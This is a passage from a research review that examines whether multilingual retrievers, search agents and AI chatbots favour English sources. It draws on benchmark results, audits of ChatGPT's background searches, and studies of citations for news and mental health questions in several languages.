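### Collections with equal availability

*The Cross-Lingual Cost* did this for English and Arabic. The researchers took two United Arab Emirates government websites that publish every document in both languages, one with 390 laws and the other with travel advice for different countries. For each document, they included only one version in the collection, chosen at random. They generated about 1,600 questions on the laws and 2,000 on travel, also choosing the language of each question at random. A fair retriever should therefore find English and Arabic documents equally often.

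The table gives the percentage of questions for which a passage with the answer was among the first 20. It also separates the English bonus *a* from the same-language bonus *b*, calculated as in the citation experiment. Multilingual-E5 is another popular open retriever.

| Retriever and collection | English question, English document | English question, Arabic document | Arabic question, English document | Arabic question, Arabic document | English bonus *a* | Same-language bonus *b* |
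|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3, laws | 86% | 56% | 89% | 92% | 13.5 | 16.5 |
| BGE-M3, travel | 93% | 79% | 91% | 93% | 6 | 8 |
| Multilingual-E5, laws | 88% | 41% | 51% | 88% | 5 | 42 |
| Multilingual-E5, travel | 95% | 64% | 55% | 90% | −2 | 33 |

Multilingual-E5 very strongly prefers documents in the same language as the question and has little or no preference for English. BGE-M3 has both preferences to a similar degree, so it treats Arabic and English almost equally when the question is in Arabic but clearly favours English when the question is in English. The margin of error on the preference for English is roughly 3 to 4 points, so that preference is clear for BGE-M3 and doubtful for Multilingual-E5.

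To check whether the retrievers represented Arabic badly, the researchers had each one search only the documents in the correct language. The differences between the four combinations then almost disappeared. BGE-M3 can evidently match an English question to an Arabic law, and fails mainly when English passages compete for the same 20 places.

These failures also make the answers less accurate. The full system with BGE-M3 answered 67% or 68% of the legal questions correctly in three of the language combinations, but only 30% when the question was in English and the document in Arabic.

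This is the best evidence that a retriever can favour English when availability is equal, and it concerns the retriever that both Park and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used. But it covers only two languages, and distinguishing an advantage for English from a disadvantage for Arabic would require a third.

Jang and colleagues tested more languages in *MLAIRE*, where every passage exists in several languages, so availability is equal. On a set with 12 languages, a retriever with no language preference would score the version in the question's language highest about 8% of the time. All 33 retrievers preferred that version, but how often they scored it highest ranged from 23% to nearly 100% of the time, with BGE-M3 at 64%.

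When the retrievers chose passages in another language, it was often a related one. They showed no general bias towards English. Some, including Multilingual-E5, often returned passages in Germanic languages, the group that includes English, for questions in Romance languages. This is consistent with the English lead that remained under DeLP in the French, Italian and Spanish rows, although the Germanic group also includes German, Dutch and other languages. Jina-ColBERT-v2 favoured East Asian languages instead.

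*What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025) also found differences between models. When the correct document was not in the language of the question, XLM-R retrieved too many documents in English and, surprisingly, Vietnamese. Multilingual-E5 preferred documents in the question's language almost as strongly as BM25, an older method that matches words. These results count against the idea that multilingual retrievers share a built-in bias towards English.

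A strong same-language preference can push correct passages out of the top results. In one example from *SHIFT* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), the collection contained the right passage in 14 languages, but ten of the first 14 results for an English question were in English, and at most one of those ten could be correct. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) removed the correct passages from the results and found that same-language passages were still overrepresented among the wrong ones, even though the collection had equal numbers of passages in every language.

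The bias can harm retrieval more when the question is in another language than when it is in English. In the *SHIFT* experiments, Multilingual-E5 found 80% of the relevant passages in other languages when the question was in English, but only 48% when it was in Hindi and 20% when it was in Chinese. BGE-M3 found 86% for English questions, 76% for Hindi and 81% for Chinese. A Hindi speaker using Multilingual-E5 would miss about half of the relevant foreign passages, including English ones, so the bias would make a system cite too few English sources.

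### Changing the ranking

The simplest remedy is to reserve places in the results for each language. *The Cross-Lingual Cost* tested this by retrieving ten Arabic and ten English passages instead of the best 20 overall. This raised the share of questions whose results included an answer by 3 to 5 points for BGE-M3 and by about 20 points for Multilingual-E5. Equal quotas work well when half of the documents are in each language. With 13 languages whose collections differ greatly in size, they could fill most of the list with irrelevant passages.

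*SHIFT* adjusts the lists of numbers that represent passages. It uses more than 500,000 passages and their translations to calculate the average difference between, for example, the Hindi and English versions. Subtracting this difference from the numbers for each Hindi passage moves them closer to those for its English translation. For Chinese questions, Multilingual-E5 found 80% of the relevant foreign passages after the adjustment, up from 20%, while BGE-M3 improved by less than a percentage point. The adjustment has to match the language of the question, so a system that serves users in many languages needs a separate version of its index for each language or some other way to adapt.

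Wang and colleagues retrained the reranker with a method they call LAURA. They fetched 100 candidates for each of about 18,000 questions and kept up to five from each language, so that no language could dominate. Four generators then answered using one passage at a time, from among the passages that had produced the best results. Passages that led to an average score of at least 0.8 out of 1 became positive examples, which the reranker learned to score above the others.

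The mix of languages in the top five moved much closer to the best case, but the answer score rose by only 1 point with the BGE reranker and about 2 points with the Qwen3 reranker. The BGE gain closes 7% of the 15-point gap. The small gains could mean that LAURA is a weak remedy, but they would also be expected if much of the gap came from having up to 13 attempts.

The gains were also uneven. Averaged over both rerankers and both generators, the score for Portuguese rose from 63.1 to 65.9 and the score for Finnish from 55.1 to 57.8. The changes for Japanese, Chinese and Korean, including a slight fall for Korean, were too small to distinguish from chance. One possible reason is that the generators were used to determine which passages counted as useful, and they may have missed the answer more often in languages they process poorly.

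### Changing the query

English pivoting translates the question into English before the search, which avoids much of the difficulty of comparing text across languages. In tests by Park and colleagues, it raised the share of Korean questions with the gold passage among the first 50 results from 15.6% to 24.8%. This is not surprising, since most of the gold passages are in English.

They then combined both languages in a method called DELTA. A language model writes one long query containing the original question, its English translation, likely article titles in both languages, alternative names and a hint about the region. If the question seems specific to a culture, the query repeats the original question up to three times to give it more weight.

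The table compares the final answers, using the same three-character score as above. Its averages cover only the seven languages other than English (Arabic, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean, Spanish and Thai), because the averages that Park and colleagues published include English for some methods but not for others.

| Generator | Original question | English pivoting | DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|
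| Qwen3-235B | 48.6 | 58.8 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.7 | 52.8 | 56.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 58.0 |

English pivoting added 10 to 12 points, and DELTA added another 3 or 4. The benefit varied by language. With Qwen3-235B, pivoting raised the score for Chinese questions by 22 points but lowered it for German by 3 and for Spanish by 2. DELTA worsened results for English questions with all three generators.

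Park and colleagues attribute the success of pivoting to the location of the gold passages, but one of their tests indicates that the generator also benefits from having the question in English. They kept the retrieved passages the same and changed only the wording of the question given to the generator. Adding the English translation raised the average score from 63.1 to 71.6, and adding all of DELTA's other material raised it to 72.9.

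Part of the improvement may come from the scoring. Qwen3-235B's scores for the seven languages range from 62.4 to 63.3 with DELTA, compared with 37.5 to 63.8 with the original questions. Scores this uniform would make sense if the system always answered in English, and the description of the prompts mentions English answers. Three characters can make up a whole word in Korean or Chinese, so a small spelling difference lowers the score more than in English. If the original questions led to answers in Korean and the translated ones to answers in English, the scores would not be comparable.

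DELTA can also help with questions whose meaning is less clear in translation. For a Korean question about when South Korea last had the Olympics, the English translation led to a passage about the country's participation in the Games, and the system answered 1988. DELTA found a passage about Games held in South Korea and gave the correct answer, 2018.

In another Korean example that counts as a failure, the question is who was president during the Korean War. DELTA led the system to Syngman Rhee, South Korea's president at the time. The benchmark's correct answer is Harry S. Truman and Dwight D. Eisenhower, because the question originally came from an English speaker, presumably an American. Someone asking in Korean might well have meant Rhee, but the benchmark would score a system higher for following the American interpretation.

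## Which languages search agents choose to search in

Retrieval benchmarks normally supply the search query, but current assistants write their own. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more queries and may send more specific ones after looking at the first results. If it searches in English for a question asked in Hindi, that choice can introduce a bias before it retrieves any documents.

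OpenAI does not explain how ChatGPT picks the language of its queries. English is often a reasonable choice, and English pivoting improved answers in benchmarks whose gold passages are mostly in English. But an agent has to choose a language for each question, and Hindi may work better for one about a road accident in Kanpur. According to OpenAI, more than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, so the choice affects many people.

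### English in ChatGPT's background searches

Rudzki reports in *ChatGPT searches in English, even when you don't* that 43% of ChatGPT's background searches for prompts in languages other than English were in English. The figure comes from an analysis of more than 10 million prompts and 20 million searches, published in February 2026 by Peec AI, a company that sells tools for tracking how often chatbots mention a brand. Peec AI included only prompts whose language matched the user's location, such as Polish prompts from Poland.

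In the same study, ChatGPT made at least one English search for 78% of non-English prompts. This figure is a share of prompts, not searches. If ChatGPT makes one Polish and one English search for a Polish question, the prompt counts in full towards the 78%, even though only half of the searches are in English. By the same measure, Turkish had the highest share, at 94%, and Spanish the lowest of the languages Rudzki names, at 66%. Rudzki also writes that every non-English session included an English search, which contradicts the 78%.

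ChatGPT made 2.3 to 2.8 searches per prompt in late January 2026, according to Peec AI. At 2.5 searches per prompt, a 43% English share means about 1.1 searches in English and 1.4 in other languages. If prompts with at least one English search had as many searches as the rest, they averaged about 1.4 in English and 1.1 in another language. So ChatGPT seems to have added English searches more often than it replaced local-language ones.

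Peec AI's customers write the prompts, and software enters them into ChatGPT every day (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT Search Often Switches To English In Fan-Out Queries*), so they are not a sample of what people ask the chatbot. Customers who track their brands probably ask mostly about products and services, but the report does not break the prompts down by subject. Peec AI also has an interest in the result, because it sells help with getting into the English sources that ChatGPT uses. Still, outsiders have few other ways to observe these searches. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that a similar firm's reports "seem to provide credible hints" about hidden design changes (*ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, 2026).

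Rudzki's examples illustrate how the searches could affect an answer. When asked in Polish for the best auction sites, ChatGPT recommended eBay and either left out Allegro, Poland's dominant marketplace, or put it far down the list. When asked in Spanish for the best cosmetics brands, it searched first in English and then in Spanish for "global" brands, though the user had not asked for global ones. Its answer included no Spanish brands. The word "global" may have mattered more than the search language, since a Spanish search for global brands also favours multinationals. Rudzki does not show what ChatGPT would have answered if it had searched only in Polish or Spanish.

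ChatGPT's search has also changed since then. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) found that 85 of 90 ChatGPT answers from July 2026 listed only one search. In August, OpenAI made a version of GPT-5.6 the default for its Free and Go plans, and the share of prompts with a single search fell from 94.0% to 43.5%, according to Peec AI. An assistant that makes several searches can try both languages instead of having to choose one, so the earlier 43% figure may no longer be accurate.

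### Server logs and scientific searches

Independent data also suggest that ChatGPT favours English, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. The marketing agency OMcollective examined the server logs of 26 multilingual websites and published the results in Search Engine Land as *Should multilingual websites add English pages for AI visibility?* The program ChatGPT uses to open pages while answering a question fetched the English version 65% to 79% of the time. Its English share was typically about 2.6 times that of Google's crawler on the same sites.

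However, these logs do not record the language of the user's question. ChatGPT may open a Belgian bank's English page because the user asked in English. Google's crawler is also a doubtful baseline, because it indexes pages whether or not many people want to read them. The agency found almost no bias towards English in Microsoft's Copilot and a slight bias against it in Google's AI answers, but it measured these by citations, so the figures are not directly comparable.

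Agents that work on scientific and programming problems search almost entirely in English. *EvoDuet* (2026) found Japanese phrases in 134 of 32,008 queries (0.42%), all for two programming-contest problems, and no other foreign language. This is weak evidence of a bias, because most of the relevant research papers are in English. Tasks that an agent cannot solve by searching in English are a better test of whether it will switch languages.

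### Tasks that need more than one language

In *COCOONBENCH*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 200 such tasks from Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia. Each task has two to four clues that together fit only one answer. They removed each clue in turn and kept the task only if the answer became ambiguous each time.

One task describes a church named after the Archangel Gabriel in an unnamed town and a monk born in a village belonging to that town. The agent has to identify the town's country, which is Bosnia and Herzegovina. Wikidata has a usable name for the church in French and for the monk in Serbian, but not for both in any one language, so the agent is supposed to search in French and Serbian.

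To define this requirement, let *R* be the set of hidden entities that an agent has to find, and Λ(*v*) the languages in which Wikidata names an entity *v*. The minimum language cover is the smallest set of languages *L* that includes a name for every entity, and its size is

τ(*R*) = min { |*L*| : *L* ∩ Λ(*v*) ≠ ∅ for every *v* in *R* }

CocoonBench includes only tasks for which τ(*R*) is at least 2, and the entities that create this requirement have no English or Chinese name in Wikidata. The researchers also searched Google for each question and each of its clues in English, Chinese and every required language, and dropped a task if any single-language search showed the answer in the titles, snippets or URLs of the results.

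Another task asks for the modern name of a settlement that was the administrative centre of a Soviet labour camp. A Latvian search shows that a veterinarian and former mayor described in one of the clues died in the camp Vyatlag. A Russian search about Vyatlag then gives the settlement's name, Lesnoy. English and Chinese searches for the clues led to other camps, and only nine of 30 runs found the answer.

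Ten recent models attempted every task in English, in Chinese and in a third language connected with one of the clues. They used Google and had up to 1,000 turns and six hours per question. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest mean accuracy, 69.7%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash the lowest, 33.8%. Neither English nor Chinese prompts worked best for every model, and the gap between a model's best and worst prompt language was at most 11.5 percentage points.

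### How the agents failed

Zeng and colleagues classified wrong answers by the first step that failed. They counted an agent as having entered a language if it made a query or opened a page in that language. The table gives each step's share of the roughly 2,380 errors they could classify.

| First failure | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Never left the prompt language (non-English prompts) | 0.5% |
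| Fell into English ("English trap") | 5.2% |
| Switched, but to languages that were not required | 22.2% |
| Entered some of the required languages but not all | 37.8% |
| Entered all of them but found none of the recorded evidence | 9.6% |
| Found evidence but not the key entity for every clue | 19.3% |
| Found the key entities but not the answer's page | 3.5% |
| Found the answer's page but still answered wrongly | 1.9% |

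Staying in the prompt language and defaulting to English together made up 5.8% of the errors. Claude Opus 4.8 made 439 searches for an art gallery, all in English, although the task required Persian, Russian, Turkish and Ukrainian. Agents much more often switched languages but missed some of the required ones. On a task that required Dutch and Ukrainian, the same model made 36 searches in Ukrainian and none in Dutch.

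The English trap made up a larger share of Claude Opus 4.8's errors (14.3%) than of any other model's, mainly because Claude Opus 4.8 made fewer errors overall. If the errors that the researchers could not classify followed the same pattern, the trap affected about 4% of all Claude Opus 4.8 runs and 5% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash runs.

The "trapped in English" category is also narrow, because it excludes any agent that made even one search in a required language. If Ukrainian was required, an agent that made 400 searches in English and one in Ukrainian would instead count as having entered some of the required languages. English can therefore dominate a search that is not counted in the 5.8%. After the agents had entered a required language, English still accounted for 33.5% of their queries in correct runs and 40.9% in incorrect ones.

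The classification also depends on the language of the prompt, because searches in that language do not count as progress. On a task that required Dutch and Polish, Claude Opus 4.8 searched in Polish but not Dutch after an English prompt, which counted as entering some of the required languages. After a Polish prompt, it searched in Ukrainian and Russian but again not in Dutch, which counted as switching to the wrong languages. Wrong-language errors were more common with prompts in the third language (34.3%) than with English ones (14.4%), and not counting searches in the prompt language probably explains part of the difference.

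It is also unclear how often the missing languages caused the errors. Of the incorrect runs, 65.7% did not enter all the required languages. Zeng and colleagues classified the correct runs the same way, and their figures imply that about 72% of those didn't either. Agents evidently often found the answer another way, perhaps on an English page about something that has no English name in Wikidata, or by an informed guess. The "required" languages are therefore needed to find the entities by their Wikidata names, but often not to answer the question.

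There is better evidence that agents benefit from searching more in these languages. The median correct run made 25.0% of its queries in required languages, compared with 13.7% for the median incorrect run, and the difference went the same way for all ten models. Harder tasks could still explain part of the difference, if agents that find nothing on them go back to English or the prompt language.

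### Whether the two results conflict

Peec AI found English in 43% of the searches for non-English prompts, while CocoonBench attributes only 5.2% of errors to the English trap. These figures are compatible because Peec AI's is a share of all searches, whatever the quality of the answer, while CocoonBench's is a share of wrong answers and leaves out agents that used a lot of English but also tried another required language. English's share of the later queries in CocoonBench, 33.5% to 40.9%, is much closer to Peec AI's figure, although a third of the CocoonBench prompts were in English.

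The questions also differ. CocoonBench excludes tasks that a simple English search can solve, so an agent that starts in English can usually tell that it has not found the answer and should try another language. Searches for ordinary shopping questions seldom fail so clearly. An English search for the best auction sites returns a plausible list, and the agent may not notice that Allegro is missing. A model could therefore be good at switching languages when English searches fail but still rely too much on English when the results look adequate.

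Peec AI's data do not show how often the English searches make answers worse. The searches could also improve answers, for example by adding a specialist source that has no Polish equivalent. Researchers could test this by running the same prompts with and without English searches and having local speakers compare the answers without knowing which was which.

*MARCA* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models on 52 questions in English and Portuguese. When each model searched the web directly, eight scored higher in Portuguese. When the models could delegate parts of the work to other agents, ten scored higher in English. Many of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The paper suggests that some models translate Portuguese questions into English before searching, which would fail for subjects such as Brazilian government posts, but it did not measure the language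 of the queries.

### When the evidence is not in English

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, tested the opposite case, where the question is in English but the evidence often is not. Their benchmark, Cross-lingual BrowseComp-Plus, has 830 difficult research questions and a fixed collection of documents. GPT-5.4 translated the evidence documents into 11 languages, and some stayed in English. In one version, all the evidence for a question was in a single language, while in the other it was spread at random over the 12 languages.

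The strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered 64.7% of the questions correctly with the original English documents. Its accuracy fell to 48.8% when the evidence was spread over several languages and to 42.3% when each question had evidence in one language, even though it made more searches per question (33.1 and 34.9, up from 28.5). The smaller GPT-OSS-20B had the same accuracy (15.2%) with about 29 searches per question in the single-language version as with two in the original English collection.

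Most of the loss came from failing to find the documents. The table shows results for Qwen3.6-35B, first when it had to search and then when the researchers gave it all the evidence. Each language had about 70 questions, so a ten-point difference between two languages could be due to chance.

| Language of the evidence | Correct after searching | Correct with the evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|
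| English | 42.9% | 92.9% |
| German | 27.5% | 94.2% |
| Spanish | 21.7% | 89.9% |
| Swahili | 17.4% | 89.9% |
| Chinese | 15.7% | 91.4% |
| Yoruba | 7.2% | 94.2% |
| Japanese | 4.3% | 73.9% |
| Zulu | 4.3% | 78.3% |

The model could read Yoruba documents well enough to answer almost every question, but it rarely found them. For Japanese and Zulu, it also had more trouble using the evidence it had.

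Lu and colleagues do not report which languages the agents searched in, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro probably searched mainly in English. With BM25, a retriever that matches words, the share of the evidence that the agent found fell from 51.1% to 18.5% when each question had evidence in one language. BM25 can easily find a Japanese document if the query contains the right Japanese words, so the fall should have been smaller if the agent had regularly searched in the language of the evidence. It may have favored English because nothing in the question indicated which other language to try.

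Training can make agents better at choosing which language to search in. In *MARS*, Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026) let agents choose which language's Wikipedia to search, using exact-word search commands. An untrained agent became less accurate as more languages became available, while a trained one stayed about as accurate or improved. The training rewarded correct answers and penalised repetitive searches, but did not prescribe a language.

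English also helped this system search in other languages. When a search found nothing, the system looked up the search terms in English Wikipedia and gave the agent any alternative names it found there. With names from Wikipedia articles, 24.3% of searches found nothing, compared with 32.2% with names the model translated itself and 39.0% with names from an outside translation service.

Training helped most in languages where the untrained agent did badly. With Qwen3.5-4B, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 45.0% to 52.0% for English questions, from 5.0% to 26.5% for Chinese ones and from 8.3% to 32.3% for Japanese ones. An earlier training method without the special handling of names reached 24.8% for Chinese, so most of the Chinese gain came from training the agent to search at all.

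## Audits of deployed chatbots and AI search

The answers and links that researchers record in an audit depend only partly on the language of the background searches. The contents of the index and the ranking of the results also affect them.

### Same-day news in six languages

The audit by Suzgun and colleagues, which included the question about the Kanpur crash, ran for 14 days in February 2026. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 multiple-choice questions from the latest articles of each of six BBC services, for a total of 2,100. The services publish in English (for the US and Canada), French (for Africa), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Local journalists write the articles, so the Hindi ones are not translations of English reports. Six chatbots answered every question with web search switched on.

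The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Each chatbot answered 350 questions per language.

| Chatbot | English | French | Arabic | Russian | Turkish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% | 94.9% | 97.7% | 98.0% | 96.3% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 96.9% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 98.0% | 95.7% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0% | 94.3% | 90.9% | 97.4% | 95.7% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7% | 90.6% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 92.6% | 82.0% |
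| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 85.7% | 87.4% | 86.9% | 85.7% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3% | 72.0% | 70.6% | 68.3% | 74.3% | 54.6% |
| Average | 91.3% | 88.9% | 89.2% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 79.3% |

All six models did worst in Hindi. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, performed worst, but the other five still made 19.6 errors a day in Hindi, compared with 6.6 to 9.6 in each of the other languages.

When the researchers removed the five answer options from one day's questions in April, overall accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%. People who ask in their own words, without listing possible answers, probably get wrong answers more often than the table suggests.

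### The sources behind the Hindi answers

For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. Suzgun and colleagues see this as a sign that the systems turn to English sources when they fail to find the Hindi article. But only 3.1% of the citations were to English Wikipedia. That is roughly ten of the about 329 links the chatbots gave each day for Hindi questions, or one for every 15 answers.

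The leading Indian outlets were the Hindustan Times (2.5%), Aaj Tak (2.2%) and India Today (2.1%), and only Aaj Tak publishes mainly in Hindi. Together with English Wikipedia, these sites account for less than a tenth of the citations. A ranking of individual sites is little evidence of what language the other cited pages are in. India has many Hindi outlets, so English Wikipedia could rank first even if most citations were to Hindi pages.

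One of the Hindi questions asked what percentage of the world's working merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gives 7%, while English sources such as Wikipedia and the site Marine Insight give 10% to 12%, though their figures cover a different scope and time. The wrong options included both 10% and 12%. GPT-5 chose 10%, although the only source it cited was an Indian site, sagarsandesh.in. Suzgun and colleagues describe answers like this as plausible globally but wrong locally.

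The mariners question is a doubtful example of harm, however, because it did not mention the BBC article or the date of the figure. Someone who wanted a reasonable estimate might have been just as satisfied with 10%. The answer counts as wrong because the question came from an article that gives the figure as 7%.

Three AI models sorted all 1,497 errors in the audit by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had failed to find relevant material, and in 32.7% it had relied on a related source with different details, as in the mariners case. Related-source errors made up similar shares of the errors in Hindi (38.5%) and French (39.5%). But the chatbots made nearly twice as many errors in Hindi as in French, so related sources led to wrong answers for about 8.0% of Hindi questions and 4.4% of French ones. That 3.6-percentage-point difference is a little over a third of the accuracy gap between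 the two languages.

This is only a rough guide to the effect of English sources. The related source was probably another Hindi article in some cases, but some searches that found nothing useful may have failed because the chatbot searched in English.

### Other explanations for the Hindi gap

Using English sources does not necessarily make answers worse. English Wikipedia was also among the three most cited sites for Arabic, Russian and Turkish questions. For Russian questions, English Wikipedia and the Guardian together received 5.4% of citations, while the most cited Russian outlet, RBC, received 2.2%. Yet accuracy in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish was within 2.4 points of accuracy in English. Something else must have lowered accuracy in Hindi, possibly a shortage of indexed pages, since Common Crawl has about 30 times as many pages in Russian as in Hindi.

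The choice of articles explains part of the gap. BBC Hindi published more local, transport and education stories, on which the chatbots did worse in every language. But when Suzgun and colleagues compared only education questions, Hindi still came last.

The chatbots' lower accuracy in Hindi seems to come from the search rather than from a poor understanding of Hindi, which should also have lowered their accuracy without search. With search off, they answered about 60% of the Hindi questions correctly, no worse than the 51% to 61% in English. Turning search on raised GPT-5's accuracy by 31 percentage points in English but only 15 in Hindi.

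Part of the difficulty may be legal, since the BBC tells AI companies' crawlers to stay off its pages and has threatened legal action against firms that collect its content without permission. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini never cited the BBC, while GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% of its answers and Grok 4 in 28.5%. A chatbot that follows the restrictions has to find the same fact elsewhere, which may be harder for an accident in a village than for peace talks.

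Grok 4 did cite the BBC, but only 2.1 times a day in Hindi, compared with 7.9 to 9.2 times a day in each of the other five languages. The BBC's general policy on crawlers is unlikely to explain the difference, since the publisher was the same in every language. Grok's search index may have lacked the Hindi pages, or its search may have ranked them too low.

The citation data don't show which sites Google's Gemini models cited, because their links go through a Google address that hides the destination from an automated count. Gemini 3 Flash averaged four links per answer, so it probably supplied about 100 links a day for Hindi questions. If the daily total of 329 includes these, English Wikipedia's share of the readable links was at least 4.5% rather than 3.1%. Gemini 3 Flash's sources are of particular interest because it was also the most accurate chatbot in Hindi.

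The researchers sent all the questions from servers in the US. Search engines adapt their results to the user's location, so someone asking from Kanpur might have received more Hindi pages. Running the same questions from India would be an easy way to find out how much of the English share is due to the servers' location.

A chatbot that consults only English sources may still find the right answer in them. Grok 4 was asked in French how much land Anta Madjiguène Ndiaye, a Senegalese captive who became a landowner in Florida, administered from 1813. BBC Afrique put the figure at about 2.02 hectares, or five acres. Grok 4 consulted Wikipedia, the US National Park Service and the academic library JSTOR, but no French source. It found the five-acre grant but answered with a later grant of 350 acres. English sources were a sensible place to look for Florida land records, and the mistake was choosing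 the wrong grant.

### Mental health questions in seven languages

News is a hard test because the relevant pages are only hours old. In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) studied mental health, a subject on which public bodies have published material for years. In June and July 2026, they asked 20 questions in English to the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview (the summary above Google's search results). Native speakers translated three of the questions into Spanish, Japanese, Ukrainian, Hindi, Nepali and Twi, a language of Ghana. These were about how depression is diagnosed, where to get help with suicidal thoughts and which sources of information to trust.

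On these questions, the products gave an average of 12.3 sources per answer in English and 9.2 in the other languages, with the fewest in Twi (7.1). The drop varied widely by product. ChatGPT averaged 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi, and a third of its Twi answers had none. Google's AI Overview gave no sources for 30% of the Hindi answers. Perplexity averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 sources in every language.

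The researchers used two measures of whether the sources suited the language. For the first, they counted links to national domains of countries where people speak it, such as .jp for Japanese. For the second, they also counted pages on other domains if the web address indicated the language, for example through a language code or native script.

| Language of the question | Links to national domains | With native-language pages elsewhere |
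|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 77.3% | 78.4% |
| Spanish | 11.3% | 46.2% |
| Ukrainian | 31.1% | 42.6% |
| Twi | 2.5% | 37.6% |
| Hindi | 11.8% | 35.9% |
| Nepali | 3.9% | 24.9% |

The figure for Twi rises fifteenfold. Over a third of the links apparently led to pages in Twi, but nearly all of those pages were on sites outside Ghana's domain, so counting national domains alone makes the products seem to send Twi speakers almost entirely to foreign material. The Spanish figure also rises, because many of the links led to pages in Spanish on US government sites such as MedlinePlus, a health information service.

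Neither column reliably measures language. A Hindi page on a .com site counts as unsuitable if its address contains no sign of Hindi, while an English page on an .in site counts as suitable. The second error could be common, since OBDILCI found that 73% of the language versions on .in sites were English. The share of links to Hindi pages could therefore be higher or lower than 35.9%.

Nguyen and colleagues write that the products consistently prioritise English citations, and give the 11.3% for Spanish as an example. That figure shows only that few links led to Spanish-speaking countries' domains. The data fit their other conclusion better, that the products cite what authoritative bodies have published in each language. Japan has many institutions that publish in Japanese, and Ukrainian questions led to pages that foreign governments had written for refugees.

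A page in the reader's language can still be wrong for the reader's country. A Spanish-language page from the US government may suit a Spanish speaker in Texas, but a US crisis line is of little use to someone in Mexico. All the annotators in this audit worked in the US, which the products could detect from the annotators' IP addresses, so someone in Mexico City might receive different links.

The researchers also sent the questions to models from the same three companies through developer interfaces. For four of the six languages, links in the right language were more common through these interfaces than in the free products, at 65.5% versus 46.2% in Spanish and 43.7% versus 35.9% in Hindi. The comparison is loose because the free products may run on different models. The audit by Suzgun and colleagues also used developer interfaces, so consumer apps may cite a different mix of languages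 than it found.

### Differences between systems

Chen and Chen (2025), in *Generative Engine Optimization*, found large differences in the share of English sources that different systems cite for the same questions, which suggests that the supply of pages on the web is not the only factor. They took 100 English requests for rankings of products such as laptops and electric cars, and had GPT-4o translate them into Chinese, Japanese, German, French and Spanish. They sent the requests to Google's ordinary web search and to search-enabled versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Perplexity.

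Across all the translated questions, Claude cited a far higher share of English sites than Google returned, while GPT-4o and Perplexity cited a lower share. Gemini cited English sites and sites in the question's language in nearly equal numbers. Claude also tended to cite the same sites whatever the language, while the sites GPT-4o cited for English and translated questions hardly overlapped.

The English share of Google's results varied widely with the language of the question. It was under a quarter for Japanese, slightly over half for Spanish and more than three quarters for Chinese. Results for French and German questions were mostly in the local language. The size of each language's web does not explain this pattern, because Japanese and Chinese have similar shares of Common Crawl, as do French and Spanish. Product reviews in Chinese may be scarcer in Google's index than Chinese pages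 in general, or Google may rank them lower.

These models are old, and the sources a system cites can change over time or depend on the subject. In the BBC audit a few months later, Claude 4.5 Sonnet cited the Hindi outlet Aaj Tak 3.7 times a day for Hindi questions, about half of the citations Aaj Tak received from the six chatbots.

Like Suzgun and colleagues, Chen and Chen classified whole sites as English or not. A Japanese page on a mainly English site would therefore count as English, which inflates the English share. In the mental health audit, a third of the Spanish citations were to Spanish pages outside the domains of Spanish-speaking countries, which gives an idea of how large this error could be.

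In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared AI summaries from Google and Baidu, China's leading search engine. They took 500 real English queries from Microsoft's search engine Bing and translated them into Chinese. Google produced a summary for about 97% of the queries in each language. Baidu did so for 82% of the Chinese queries but only 4% of the English ones.

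Google's summaries drew on 2,843 websites for the Chinese queries and 2,677 for the English ones, but only 179 of the 5,341 distinct sites (3.4%) appeared in both sets. Google evidently did not just reuse its sources for the English queries and translate the answer. It could still prefer English sources, because the sites it cited only for Chinese queries could include English ones. The count also treats the Chinese and English Wikipedias as separate sites and gives a site cited once as much weight as one cited hundreds of times.

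The answers were much more alike than the sources. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the typical similarity between Google's Chinese and English summaries was 0.79. The measure covers only the beginning of longer summaries and could miss a difference in a single number or name, the kind that mattered in the mariners question.

Baidu cited a narrower range of sites than Google did in its Chinese summaries. Baidu's top site received 27.1% of its citations, compared with 6.6% for Google's. Baidu's own services, including its encyclopedia, were among its most cited sites. A Chinese company favouring its own pages would look like a preference for Chinese in an audit that counted only languages. Li and colleagues could not separate the effect of the search engine from that of the language because Baidu produced too few English summaries to compare.

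### Why citations alone cannot reveal a preference

For a Hindi question, and leaving other languages aside, citations depend on preference and availability roughly as follows:

*English citations* / *Hindi citations* = *preference* × (*useful English pages* / *useful Hindi pages*)

The pages on the right are those in the system's index. A preference of 1 means that the system treats both languages equally. An audit measures only the left side. Suppose 60% of the citations are in English and 40% in Hindi, a ratio of 1.5. If English makes up 60% of the useful pages in the index, the preference is 1. If it makes up a third of them, the preference is 3. If it makes up three quarters, the preference is 0.5, so the system favours Hindi even though most of its citations are in English.

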